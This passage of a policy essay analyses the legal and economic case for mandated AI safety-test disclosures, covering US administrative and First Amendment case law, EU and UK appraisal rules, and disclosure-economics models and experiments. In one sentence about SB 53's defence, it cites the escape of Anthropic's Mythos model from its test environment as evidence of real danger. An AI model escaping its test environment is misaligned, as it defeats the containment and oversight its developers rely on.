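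The same court was much more lenient in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014). In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress had ordered the SEC to make companies investigate and report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups financed themselves through mining. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. It did not quantify the benefits, which it expected to go mainly to people in the region, because it lacked the data.

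The manufacturers argued that the SEC couldn't adopt such a costly rule without determining whether it would do any good. The court disagreed, holding that an agency need not "measure the immeasurable" or produce a rigorous quantitative analysis unless a statute requires it. The judges added that lives saved would be hard to compare with a cost in dollars. They also let the SEC rely on Congress's judgement that the disclosures would help bring peace. On free-speech grounds, they struck down the requirement to say that products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

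The cases came out differently mainly for two reasons. Congress had required the SEC to write the minerals rule but had only allowed it to write the election rule. The SEC had also estimated the minerals rule's costs and explained why it couldn't estimate the benefits. Its failure to explain such gaps had helped get the earlier election rule struck down.

If the SEC decided on its own to make listed AI companies report their safety tests, its position would resemble the one in *Business Roundtable*. It would need to estimate what the reports cost to prepare, support its predictions about how investors would use them, and answer serious objections. It could leave the value of a prevented catastrophe unquantified if it explained why. But it could rely less on the minerals case, since it couldn't cite a decision by Congress that the disclosures were worth having.

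The Supreme Court has also declined to require data from agencies in every case. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), opponents said that the FCC had loosened its limits on media ownership without good figures on how this would affect stations owned by women and minorities. The Court unanimously upheld the change, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, does not require an agency to run its own empirical studies. The FCC had considered the sparse data it had, asked for more, and made a reasonable prediction. That case concerned deregulation, but the same statute governs new rules. An agency that asked developers for test data and received little could cite the ruling to defend a disclosure rule, if it dealt honestly with the gaps.

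### Why a legislature can act on less

California's legislators had no legal duty to identify a market failure, quantify it or compare alternatives when they passed SB 53. Executive orders bind agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress or to state legislatures. When an economic statute is challenged as arbitrary, courts generally uphold it if they can imagine a rational reason for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". That standard easily covers New York's bare assertion that "not all developers" publish enough.

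Legislators receive some economic information. Committees analyze bills, and for major federal bills the Congressional Budget Office estimates whether new duties on private firms would cost more than a set amount. Companies also supply information while pursuing their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). None of this is an independent finding of market failure.

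Courts can still strike down a state law on other constitutional grounds. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favours free markets, notes that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force has a mandate to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In one version of that claim, a court weighs the law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and may strike down even an evenhanded law if the burden is clearly excessive. But the challenger has to prove that the burden is excessive, so a state can win without measuring the benefits.

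These duties apply again when an agency writes rules under a statute, but they mostly concern how to carry out a choice the legislature has already made. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, decide by regulation which federal reporting rules can stand in for the state's. The office must show by substantial evidence that such a regulation is necessary to carry out the statute's purpose, but it doesn't have to show that SB 53 itself was necessary. It must also assess the economic impact on businesses, in much more detail if that impact exceeds $50 million a year. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services would have to publish a statement of the needs, benefits, costs and alternatives for a proposed rule. If it couldn't estimate the costs, it would have to explain why.

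At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would have a similar effect. If Congress ordered the Commerce Department to require incident reports, the rule would be "required by law" under Executive Order 12866. The department would have to justify its deadlines and definitions, but not the reporting duty itself.

Critics can fairly object that, under this arrangement, nobody may ever examine whether the market fails. The legislature doesn't have to investigate the question, and the agency can then rely on the legislature's decision, as the SEC did with the minerals rule. *Ten Principles for Better Regulation* accepts that agencies must follow the statute and therefore urges Congress to keep the same principles in mind when it legislates. That is a reasonable argument about how legislators should behave, but it gives a developer no ground for challenging SB 53. Legislators also answer to voters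 and may pursue aims other than efficient markets, including public safety and public access to information.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission assesses bills before it proposes them, while American legislators can choose to regulate without any such analysis. Under the Commission's Better Regulation guidelines, an impact assessment starts by using evidence to define the problem, its causes and the people it affects. The cause may be a market failure, but it may also be faulty existing regulation, unfairness or biases in how people make decisions. The assessment then explains why the EU should act and compares the options. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission that includes outside experts, reviews the draft and can ask for more work.

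The Commission published such an assessment with its proposed AI Act in April 2021. It described risks to safety and fundamental rights, weak enforcement powers, legal uncertainty, public mistrust and possible conflicts between national rules. But the proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added those later and agreed on the "systemic risk" category in December 2023. They did so without a comparable impact assessment. The compliance estimate that Thierer quoted in June 2023 therefore can't measure the cost of the final duties for frontier developers.

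The omission was probably lawful. Parliament and the Council have agreed to assess the effects of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. In *Czech Republic v. Parliament and Council* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a firearms directive although the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment. The judges accepted that the lawmakers had enough other information to judge whether the measure was proportionate. The EU's guidelines are more demanding than anything that binds a US legislature, but they were largely not applied to the duty to evaluate and report on frontier models.

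In the United Kingdom, the Treasury's Green Book tells officials how to appraise policies and spending. They must give a rationale for intervening, then compare the options with what would happen under existing arrangements. Market failure is a standard rationale, but officials may also rely on a strategic objective or on how costs and benefits fall on different groups. They should describe important effects they can't express in money. The Green Book guides the departments that draft bills and does not restrict what Parliament may enact.

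### The disclosure standard the FCC was asked to consider

In December 2025, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14365 to curb state AI laws. The order directed the FCC, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the FCC must begin within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes an evaluation of state AI laws.

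That evaluation was due on March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had not completed or announced it. On June 22, the Washington Legal Foundation's commentary still found no evaluation and described the FCC as "in limbo". According to FedScoop, the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, had told Congress, "We're going to initiate a proceeding", and said that the agency was open-minded about the outcome. But the FCC appears not to have opened one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the year's attempts to override state AI laws, including the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC policy statement, but as of November 29 it mentions no FCC proceeding.

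A separate, earlier FCC inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wired networks also asked about state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia replied that the FCC's power over such obstacles does not reach "decisions made by software". A disclosure standard for AI models would raise a similar problem, since the FCC would first have to find a statute that lets it regulate the models' developers.

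If the FCC found one, it would also have to explain to OIRA, which now reviews its significant rules, why the standard is needed. It could cite the cost of complying with conflicting state laws, because Executive Order 12866 covers failures of public institutions as well as private markets. That cost would be a reason to replace several disclosure rules with one. To justify requiring any disclosure at all, the FCC would need evidence of what developers withhold and whom it harms, or an instruction from Congress.

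## What free-speech law asks before the state compels disclosure

A legislature may pass most economic laws on speculation alone. But SB 53 makes companies publish statements, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. When a company challenges a disclosure mandate on free-speech grounds, the state must justify the law with reasons and usually evidence. Such a suit is probably a developer's best way to make legislators show that they were addressing a real problem.

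### Three levels of review

How much the state must show depends on what it makes the company say. Courts require the least when the state compels commercial speech, which they usually define as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. Advertisements are the standard example, but courts have also included contract negotiations and product warnings.

The lowest level of review comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court sided with Ohio on this point. It held that a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.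 Ohio didn't have to survey clients to show confusion, because the Court thought the risk was obvious. Several appeals courts have since applied *Zauderer* to disclosures with other purposes, such as protecting health.

If a commercial disclosure doesn't meet *Zauderer*'s conditions, courts generally apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must then have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

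Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when the state dictates the content of noncommercial speech. The state needs a compelling interest, and the law fails if a less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Few laws survive this test, so whether a disclosure counts as commercial speech often decides the case.

### How real the problem must be

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court showed that a state can lose even under the most lenient standard. California had required pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to display notices. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres had to say they had no medical licence.

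The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed clinics' notice, which was controversial and concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own. The unlicensed centres' notice stated a plain fact about the centres themselves, but the Court found that it would probably fail even under *Zauderer*. A disclosure has to remedy a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical", and California had offered no evidence that women mistook the centres for licensed clinics. The Court also found the notice too burdensome, because centres had to include it in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

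This standard falls between two of the three described earlier, a plausible mechanism and evidence that the failure occurs. California had a plausible mechanism, since a woman could easily mistake an unlicensed centre for a clinic, but it lost because it offered no evidence. A "potentially real" harm need not have happened already, though. Intermediate scrutiny is closer to the middle standard. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court required a state to show that the harms it cites are real and that its rule will reduce them to a material degree. Courts have accepted studies, anecdotes and even common sense as proof, and they don't require the state to measure the harm.

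The harm can be deception, injury or danger to the public, so the state does not have to show an economic market failure. A state that proved a market failure could still lose if its disclosure rule did little to correct it. A court applying *NIFLA* to New York's finding that "not all developers" publish enough would ask which developers fell short and what harm could follow.

### Conflict minerals

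A disclosure rule can pass economic review but fail free-speech review, as in the minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's economic reasoning but rejected the "conflict free" label on free-speech grounds. The full court then widened *Zauderer* in a case about meat labels. The same three judges reconsidered the minerals case in August 2015 and reached the same result by two votes to one.

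The majority held that *Zauderer* applies only to advertising and labels at the point of sale, which would exclude a report to investors. It added that the SEC would lose even under *Zauderer*, because the claim that the label would help bring peace to the Congo was speculative. The judges had accepted Congress's prediction when they reviewed the SEC's economic analysis, but they refused to rely on it to justify compelled speech. They also found that "conflict free" was not a neutral description, because it made a company accept moral responsibility for a war.

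The full court declined to rehear the case, so the 2015 decision stands. Companies still have to investigate their minerals and file reports, because the manufacturers contested only the label on free-speech grounds. The D.C. Circuit hears many challenges to federal agencies, so its narrow reading of *Zauderer* could matter if the SEC or the FCC wrote a disclosure rule for AI.

### Content moderation and greenhouse gases

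A challenge to SB 53 would come before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), that court considered AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they define and handle hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other contentious content. They also had to supply statistics on the posts they flagged. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counted at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law.

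The court ruled that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. According to the passages in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024), a platform's existing moderation policies may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those policies are a different kind of speech. To file the reports, a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State", which would reveal whether it thought the state's categories were worth defining. X did not appeal over a separate duty to post terms of service, and that duty remained in force. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions the court had rejected.

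On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in ruling on California's climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 261 requires companies to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

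The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It classed these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company that bear on investment. Applying intermediate scrutiny, it accepted that the state has substantial interests in reducing information asymmetries for investors and in reducing emissions. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by roughly 7% to 8%. The court did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* standard applied.

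California also claimed an interest in preventing misleading speech, but lost on that point. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court found no record of companies routinely misleading the public when discussing climate change. A state can therefore rely on a recognised market failure, but it needs evidence for each problem it claims to solve.

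But the court held that the rest of the climate regime would probably fail strict scrutiny, partly because California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead. Emissions by suppliers and customers were too far removed from the reporting company for their disclosure to count as commercial speech, and the court thought investors would learn little from estimates based on industry averages. SB 261 required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy.

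This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, so the trial court has yet to decide the merits. It must also decide whether SB 253 can survive without the rule on suppliers and customers. One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked all of SB 253. He argued in dissent that information doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

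### Training data

The closest case about AI concerns AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming that it compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. At the trial court, xAI argued that consumers don't care about training data, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026). Whitmer and Rashkovich support the law and compare the summary to an ingredient label.

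On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on its free-speech claim but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A challenger seeking an early injunction therefore also needs evidence, even though the state must ultimately justify the law.

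The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the climate ruling and an earlier one on drug prices. They had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

One weakness of AB 2013 is that the disclosures it requires are poorly matched to its purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the goals of such laws with the disclosures that would achieve them, and calls this kind of mismatch a "specification gap". For example, people can learn from a general description of a dataset that it contains personal information, but not whether it contains theirs. The paper's argument is about policy, but a lawyer could use it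 to claim that the law doesn't directly advance the state's interest. In its brief supporting California, the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for a relaxed standard, under which the state may require disclosure simply to inform users about a commercial product if the burden on the company is modest.

### A summary of catastrophic-risk tests

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds, so the decision on AB 2013 will probably be the best guide to how such a suit would go in California. That decision would not bind courts hearing challenges to the New York and Illinois laws.

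Suppose a developer reports in its summary that testers got a usable answer to a forbidden biology question in 3 of every 100 attempts, and that the model doesn't pose a material risk of contributing to a biological attack. The first statement is a fact about the company's own product, much like a factory's emissions. The second is a prediction that depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what else they would need and how well other defences work. A statement that the result falls below the threshold in the developer's own framework is between the two, because it reports how the company applied its own rule.

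SB 53 requires a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so it probably covers some of these judgements. A challenger would compare it with SB 261, which also required predictions, and with AB 587, because the state defines "catastrophic risk" and the company must organise its report around that definition. The challenger would also argue, following Judge Bennett, that a safety report on a website does not propose a transaction. If a court accepted this and applied strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why a confidential report to the state would not be enough.

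The challenger could also argue that scientists disagree about the danger. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit rejected a compulsory cancer warning for foods containing acrylamide, a chemical that forms during frying and baking, because experts disputed whether it causes cancer in people. The court found the warning both controversial and misleading (Broggi, 2022, *This Blog Post May Cause Cancer In California*). The next year, in *NAWG v. Rob Bonta*, it rejected a similar warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, partly because California had less burdensome ways to spread its message. For AI, a challenger could cite *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which found that Wikipedia offered pointers on making a pandemic pathogen much like those that chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise, though that comparison is weak evidence about current models.

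California has a good argument for distinguishing SB 53 from the laws in the warning cases. Those laws made companies deliver the state's message, while a developer under SB 53 writes its own summary and can report that it found no serious risk. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and can redact trade secrets. The summary describes a product the developer sells, so it is at least as closely tied to a transaction as emissions figures are to an investment. To justify the requirement, the state could cite both buyers' lack of information and the danger to the public. The escape of Anthropic's Mythos model from its test environment would help show that the danger is more than hypothetical.

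The state would find it harder to show that publishing summaries reduces the danger. California had studies of what happened when companies reported their emissions, but is unlikely to have anything comparable for a law that took effect in January 2026. A sensible explanation of how customers and outside experts would use the results might be enough under *Zauderer*, but under intermediate scrutiny the state would want examples, such as a developer fixing a flaw that a researcher found in a published test.

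Under current case law, a duty to publish test results and describe the methods would probably survive in the Ninth Circuit, but a duty to give an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is would be at serious risk of being struck down. If the two duties are severable, a court could block the duty to give an opinion and leave the duty to report results in force.

### Filing with the state instead

Confidential reports are easier to defend because they don't make a company address the public and the state can tie them to its investigation of accidents, though they still compel the company to communicate. The drug-price ruling that the judges cited in the xAI hearing appears to be the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report pricing information to a state agency. The court treated the reports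 as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. An incident report under SB 53 is at least as factual as those pricing reports, because it records a past event. The quarterly summaries of risk from models used inside the company require more judgement.

Courts can strike down a reporting duty even when the reports stay confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities confidentially give the state the names of their major donors. The state said it needed the names to detect fraud, but it had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. The ruling rested on donors' freedom of association, which reporting a developer's test results doesn't threaten. Even so, California's Office of Emergency Services could better defend the reports it collects from developers if it could show that someone reads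 them and acts on them.

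## Whether developers would publish test results without a mandate

If California had to defend SB 53 in court, it would want to show that, without a mandate, developers withhold results that buyers and the public could use. Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that they would. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may voluntarily reveal even mediocre quality because buyers treat silence as a bad sign, a process economists call unravelling. This gives critics of disclosure mandates a more precise argument than the claim that markets provide accountability, because it specifies the conditions under which a mandate would be pointless.

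### Five developers and their buyers

Suppose five developers sell models with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer knows its own score from testing. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they will pay one dollar for each point they expect. If no developer publishes its score, buyers will pay each developer $60, the average.

The developer with 100 publishes its results so that it can charge $100. Buyers realise that the other four average only 50 and cut their offers to $50. The developer with 80 would now lose $30 by staying silent, so it publishes too. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 does the same. The developer with 20 can stay silent, but buyers know that it must have 20. They end up fully informed although no law required anyone to publish.

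Competition for buyers would lead all developers to publish their test results without a mandate only if buyers can verify the results, publishing is free, buyers know that every developer has results, and buyers care enough about safety to pay for it. None of these conditions holds completely for frontier models.

### When publishing is costly

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a cost. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers $15. The developers with 100, 80 and 60 still publish. The developer with 40 would keep $25 if it published, but if it stays silent, buyers who can't tell it from the developer with 20 will pay it $30. Both therefore stay silent. If the cost rises to $25, the developer with 60 also stays silent, because it would keep $35 by publishing and get $40 by not publishing.

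A company that has already run its tests can summarise them with little extra work, but publishing the results can hurt it. A detailed account of how a biology filter fails may help attackers. It may also help plaintiffs, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests is one reason companies publish less about risks than about capabilities.

If publishing a test result would help an attacker, society loses as well as the company, so withholding the result may be right and a mandate should allow that, as New York's does by permitting redactions. A lawsuit by an injured customer, by contrast, mostly moves money from the developer to the customer. A developer that hides a bad result to avoid such a lawsuit protects itself at the customer's expense, which is much closer to a market failure.

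### When buyers can't tell hiding from not testing

In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, buyers can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test, so they can't punish silence as harshly as in the five-developer example.

Let quality lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let q be the probability that a developer has test results. Developers with results above some threshold x publish them, and developers with results below x keep quiet. The silent developers are then a mixture. Out of all developers, a share of 1 − q have no results, and their average quality is 1/2. A share of q·x have results below x, and their average quality is x/2. Buyers pay a silent developer the average quality of the mixture:

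[(1 − q)/2 + q·x²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q·x]

A developer whose result is exactly x earns x if it publishes. It must earn the same by staying silent, or the threshold would be somewhere else. Setting the average equal to x and rearranging gives:

q·x²/2 + (1 − q)·x − (1 − q)/2 = 0

If half of developers have results (q = 0.5), x is about 0.41, so a developer hides any result in the bottom 41% of the range. If 90% have results, x falls to about 0.24, so nearly a quarter of results still stay hidden. Buyers then have much more reason to be suspicious of silence, because about 68% of the silent developers are hiding something, compared with 29% when only half have results. x reaches zero only when buyers are certain that every developer has tested.

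Buyers in this model don't overpay on average, because they discount silence by the right amount, but nondisclosure still damages developers' incentives. At q = 0.5, a developer that improves a filter from 0.1 to 0.3 earns nothing from the improvement, because it would stay silent and collect 0.41 either way. An honest developer that hasn't tested also collects 0.41, although its AI model is worth 0.5 on average.

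For frontier models, q varies by test. The largest developers say publicly that they test for dangerous capabilities, so buyers can be almost certain that some results exist. They can be much less sure that a company had skilled testers attack its biology filter for two hundred hours. Dye's model therefore predicts that developers will publish results from the tests everyone expects but can more easily withhold results from unusual ones, including the most demanding.

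Private evaluators won't necessarily remove this doubt. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a for-profit certifier and finds that it designs its services so that some sellers get tested and others stay uninformed. As in Dye's model, this mixture leads to partial disclosure. A regulator trying to maximise transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers take.

### Results that buyers can't check or don't want

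Unravelling also fails if a developer with a score of 20 can claim 100. Laws against deceptive practices discourage outright lies, but a developer can still make a weak filter look strong with an easy or hurried test. Few companies publish enough to rule this out. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed, only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests, and none released them for its safeguard tests.

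Developers' control over the test also affects what kind of result they publish. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a seller that starts out uninformed and can choose and pay for a test. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for passing. A developer's announcement that its model is below the danger threshold in its framework is a pass/fail result. Each developer sets its own threshold, and the result doesn't let a buyer compare two models that both passed.

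Some buyers don't know there is a risk to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, show in a model with a single seller that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of unaware customers grows. Publishing a warning would alert these customers to the risk. The seller discloses more if it can aim the information at people who already know about the risk. A frontier developer can do this by showing test results to a bank's security team under a confidentiality agreement, which leaves smaller customers and the public uninformed.

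Large customers put some pressure on developers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors, procurement departments and investors can reward safer AI companies, much as insurers have pushed owners of commercial buildings to replace their roofs. An insurer that charged more when a developer withheld its test results would give the developer a financial reason to disclose them. But Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces are enough, and they want standardised disclosures to support these mechanisms. They also note that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. A customer whose losses the provider will cover has less reason to ask for test results. Customers also have little reason to pay for results about harm that would fall on other people.

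### Why a mandate could reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) reaches a paradoxical theoretical result that is also a warning for supporters of mandates: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

Suppose a developer doesn't know its score, which is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and a test to find out costs $5. If everyone obeys a mandate to publish test results, buyers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, so they pay it the average of $60. If the developer tests, it has to publish whatever it finds, which also brings in $60 on average but leaves only $55 after the cost of the test. It therefore makes more by not testing, so buyers learn nothing about its score.

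Without the mandate, the developer can't prove that it hasn't tested. If buyers kept paying silent developers $60, it could test in secret, publish a score of 80 or 100 and hide anything lower. It would earn $72 on average, or $67 after the cost of the test. Buyers expect this and pay silent developers less, and the process continues as in the first example until every developer tests and publishes.

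Whether the lost testing matters depends on what people could have done with the results. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) distinguishes information that can raise a product's value from information that only reveals the value in advance. In the example above, the test only reveals a score that was already fixed, so the $5 is wasted for society as a whole. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to gather information, and that requiring them to disclose what they know is desirable.

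A seller will often test under a mandate if it can use what it learns. Suppose a developer that discovers a score of 20 can fix the fault and raise the score to 60. Its average score after testing is then 68, so it earns $63 after the cost of the test, compared with $60 if it doesn't test. Frontier safety tests are often useful in this way, because a developer that finds a hole in a filter can usually patch it.

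Shavell later reached a less favourable conclusion about mandates in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), written with Mitchell Polinsky. In their analysis, customers benefit from knowing a product's risk even if the seller can't change it, because they can decide whether to buy. A mandate gets more of the existing information to customers, but companies gather more information when they are free to hide bad results. The second effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better overall. Polinsky and Shavell note that the threat of liability for nondisclosure weakens the incentive to test in the same way. If sellers always have to pay for the harm their products cause, the choice between the two rules makes no difference, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

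Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that the favourable result for mandates assumes buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. If the seller already knows more, a mandate no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. This seems to fit AI companies, since a frontier developer learns a great deal about a model before formal safety tests begin, by watching it during training and using it internally. Under a mandate, the developer that most suspects its filter is weak may have the most to gain from skipping the test.

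All four of these papers are theoretical, so they show that a mandate could reduce testing, but not by how much. Developers have reasons to test that the papers' models leave out, such as avoiding an embarrassing incident after release. The laws also differ in how well they guard against the problem. Because the EU and, indirectly, New York also require testing, a large developer there can't just stop. But in New York it can promise less in the next version of its framework, or drop a demanding test that nobody expected it to run. If mandates are reducing testing, the effect would probably appear there first.

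### Laboratory evidence on silence

Unravelling depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

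Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, only senders with a 1 would have stayed silent. How much senders withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. For example, if a receiver responds to silence by guessing 3, the middle of the range, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, and the guess is twice the true average of 1.5.

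Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust when players did not get repeated feedback. A company that uses a chatbot every day gets plenty of feedback on the chatbot's mistakes, but almost none on whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. But a hospital's procurement department has more time and expertise than a player in a laboratory, so the experiment probably overstates how trusting large customers are.

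A VoxEU column on the research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company does not disclose information. For frontier models, an authority could do this by listing which developers have published results for which tests. This would be much less intrusive than requiring publication, but it would help only buyers who looked at the list and cared about the risk.

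### An experimental market with bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when buyers can't judge the quality of AI systems. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for every correct answer.

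Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. The researchers call the bad systems lemons, after Akerlof's used cars. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was only partly informative because a third of the lemons also had a high score. A final group, which faced nine lemons, also saw a label for data quality and could identify the good system with certainty.

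| Lemons among the ten systems | Information added | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy label | 36.4 |
| 6 | Accuracy label | 23.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy label | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 91.4 |

With three lemons, the accuracy label therefore helped participants get a little more than one extra answer right in every ten. Participants who saw it didn't delegate more often, but they chose better systems when they delegated. The label became less useful as the number of lemons rose, because the share of high-scoring systems that were good fell from seven in eight with three lemons to one in four with nine.

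Participants without labels learned little over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the share of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Even with full information, participants who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time delegated only 58% of their decisions.

The experiment supports the claims that hidden quality hurts buyers and that even incomplete disclosure can help them. It doesn't show that developers withhold information, because the simulated systems had no owners deciding what to publish. It also prevented participants from relying on reputation, the main mechanism that Chilson and Rinehart expect to discipline AI companies. Frontier developers are few and well known, but the pool of systems in the experiment changed after every decision, so participants couldn't return to a supplier that had served them well.

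### What developers have published

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the broadest picture of companies' actual behaviour. Its researchers, mostly at American universities, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to rules for users. They assessed the model each company considered its flagship in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

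The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't a like-for-like measure of how secretive companies were. As Wan and colleagues explain, 55 of the 100 questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. The list of companies also changed. The number of companies that agreed to prepare a report may be a better guide. It fell from 14 for the 2024 edition to seven, of the 23 contacted, in 2025.

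The answers on testing are more useful here than the overall score.

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

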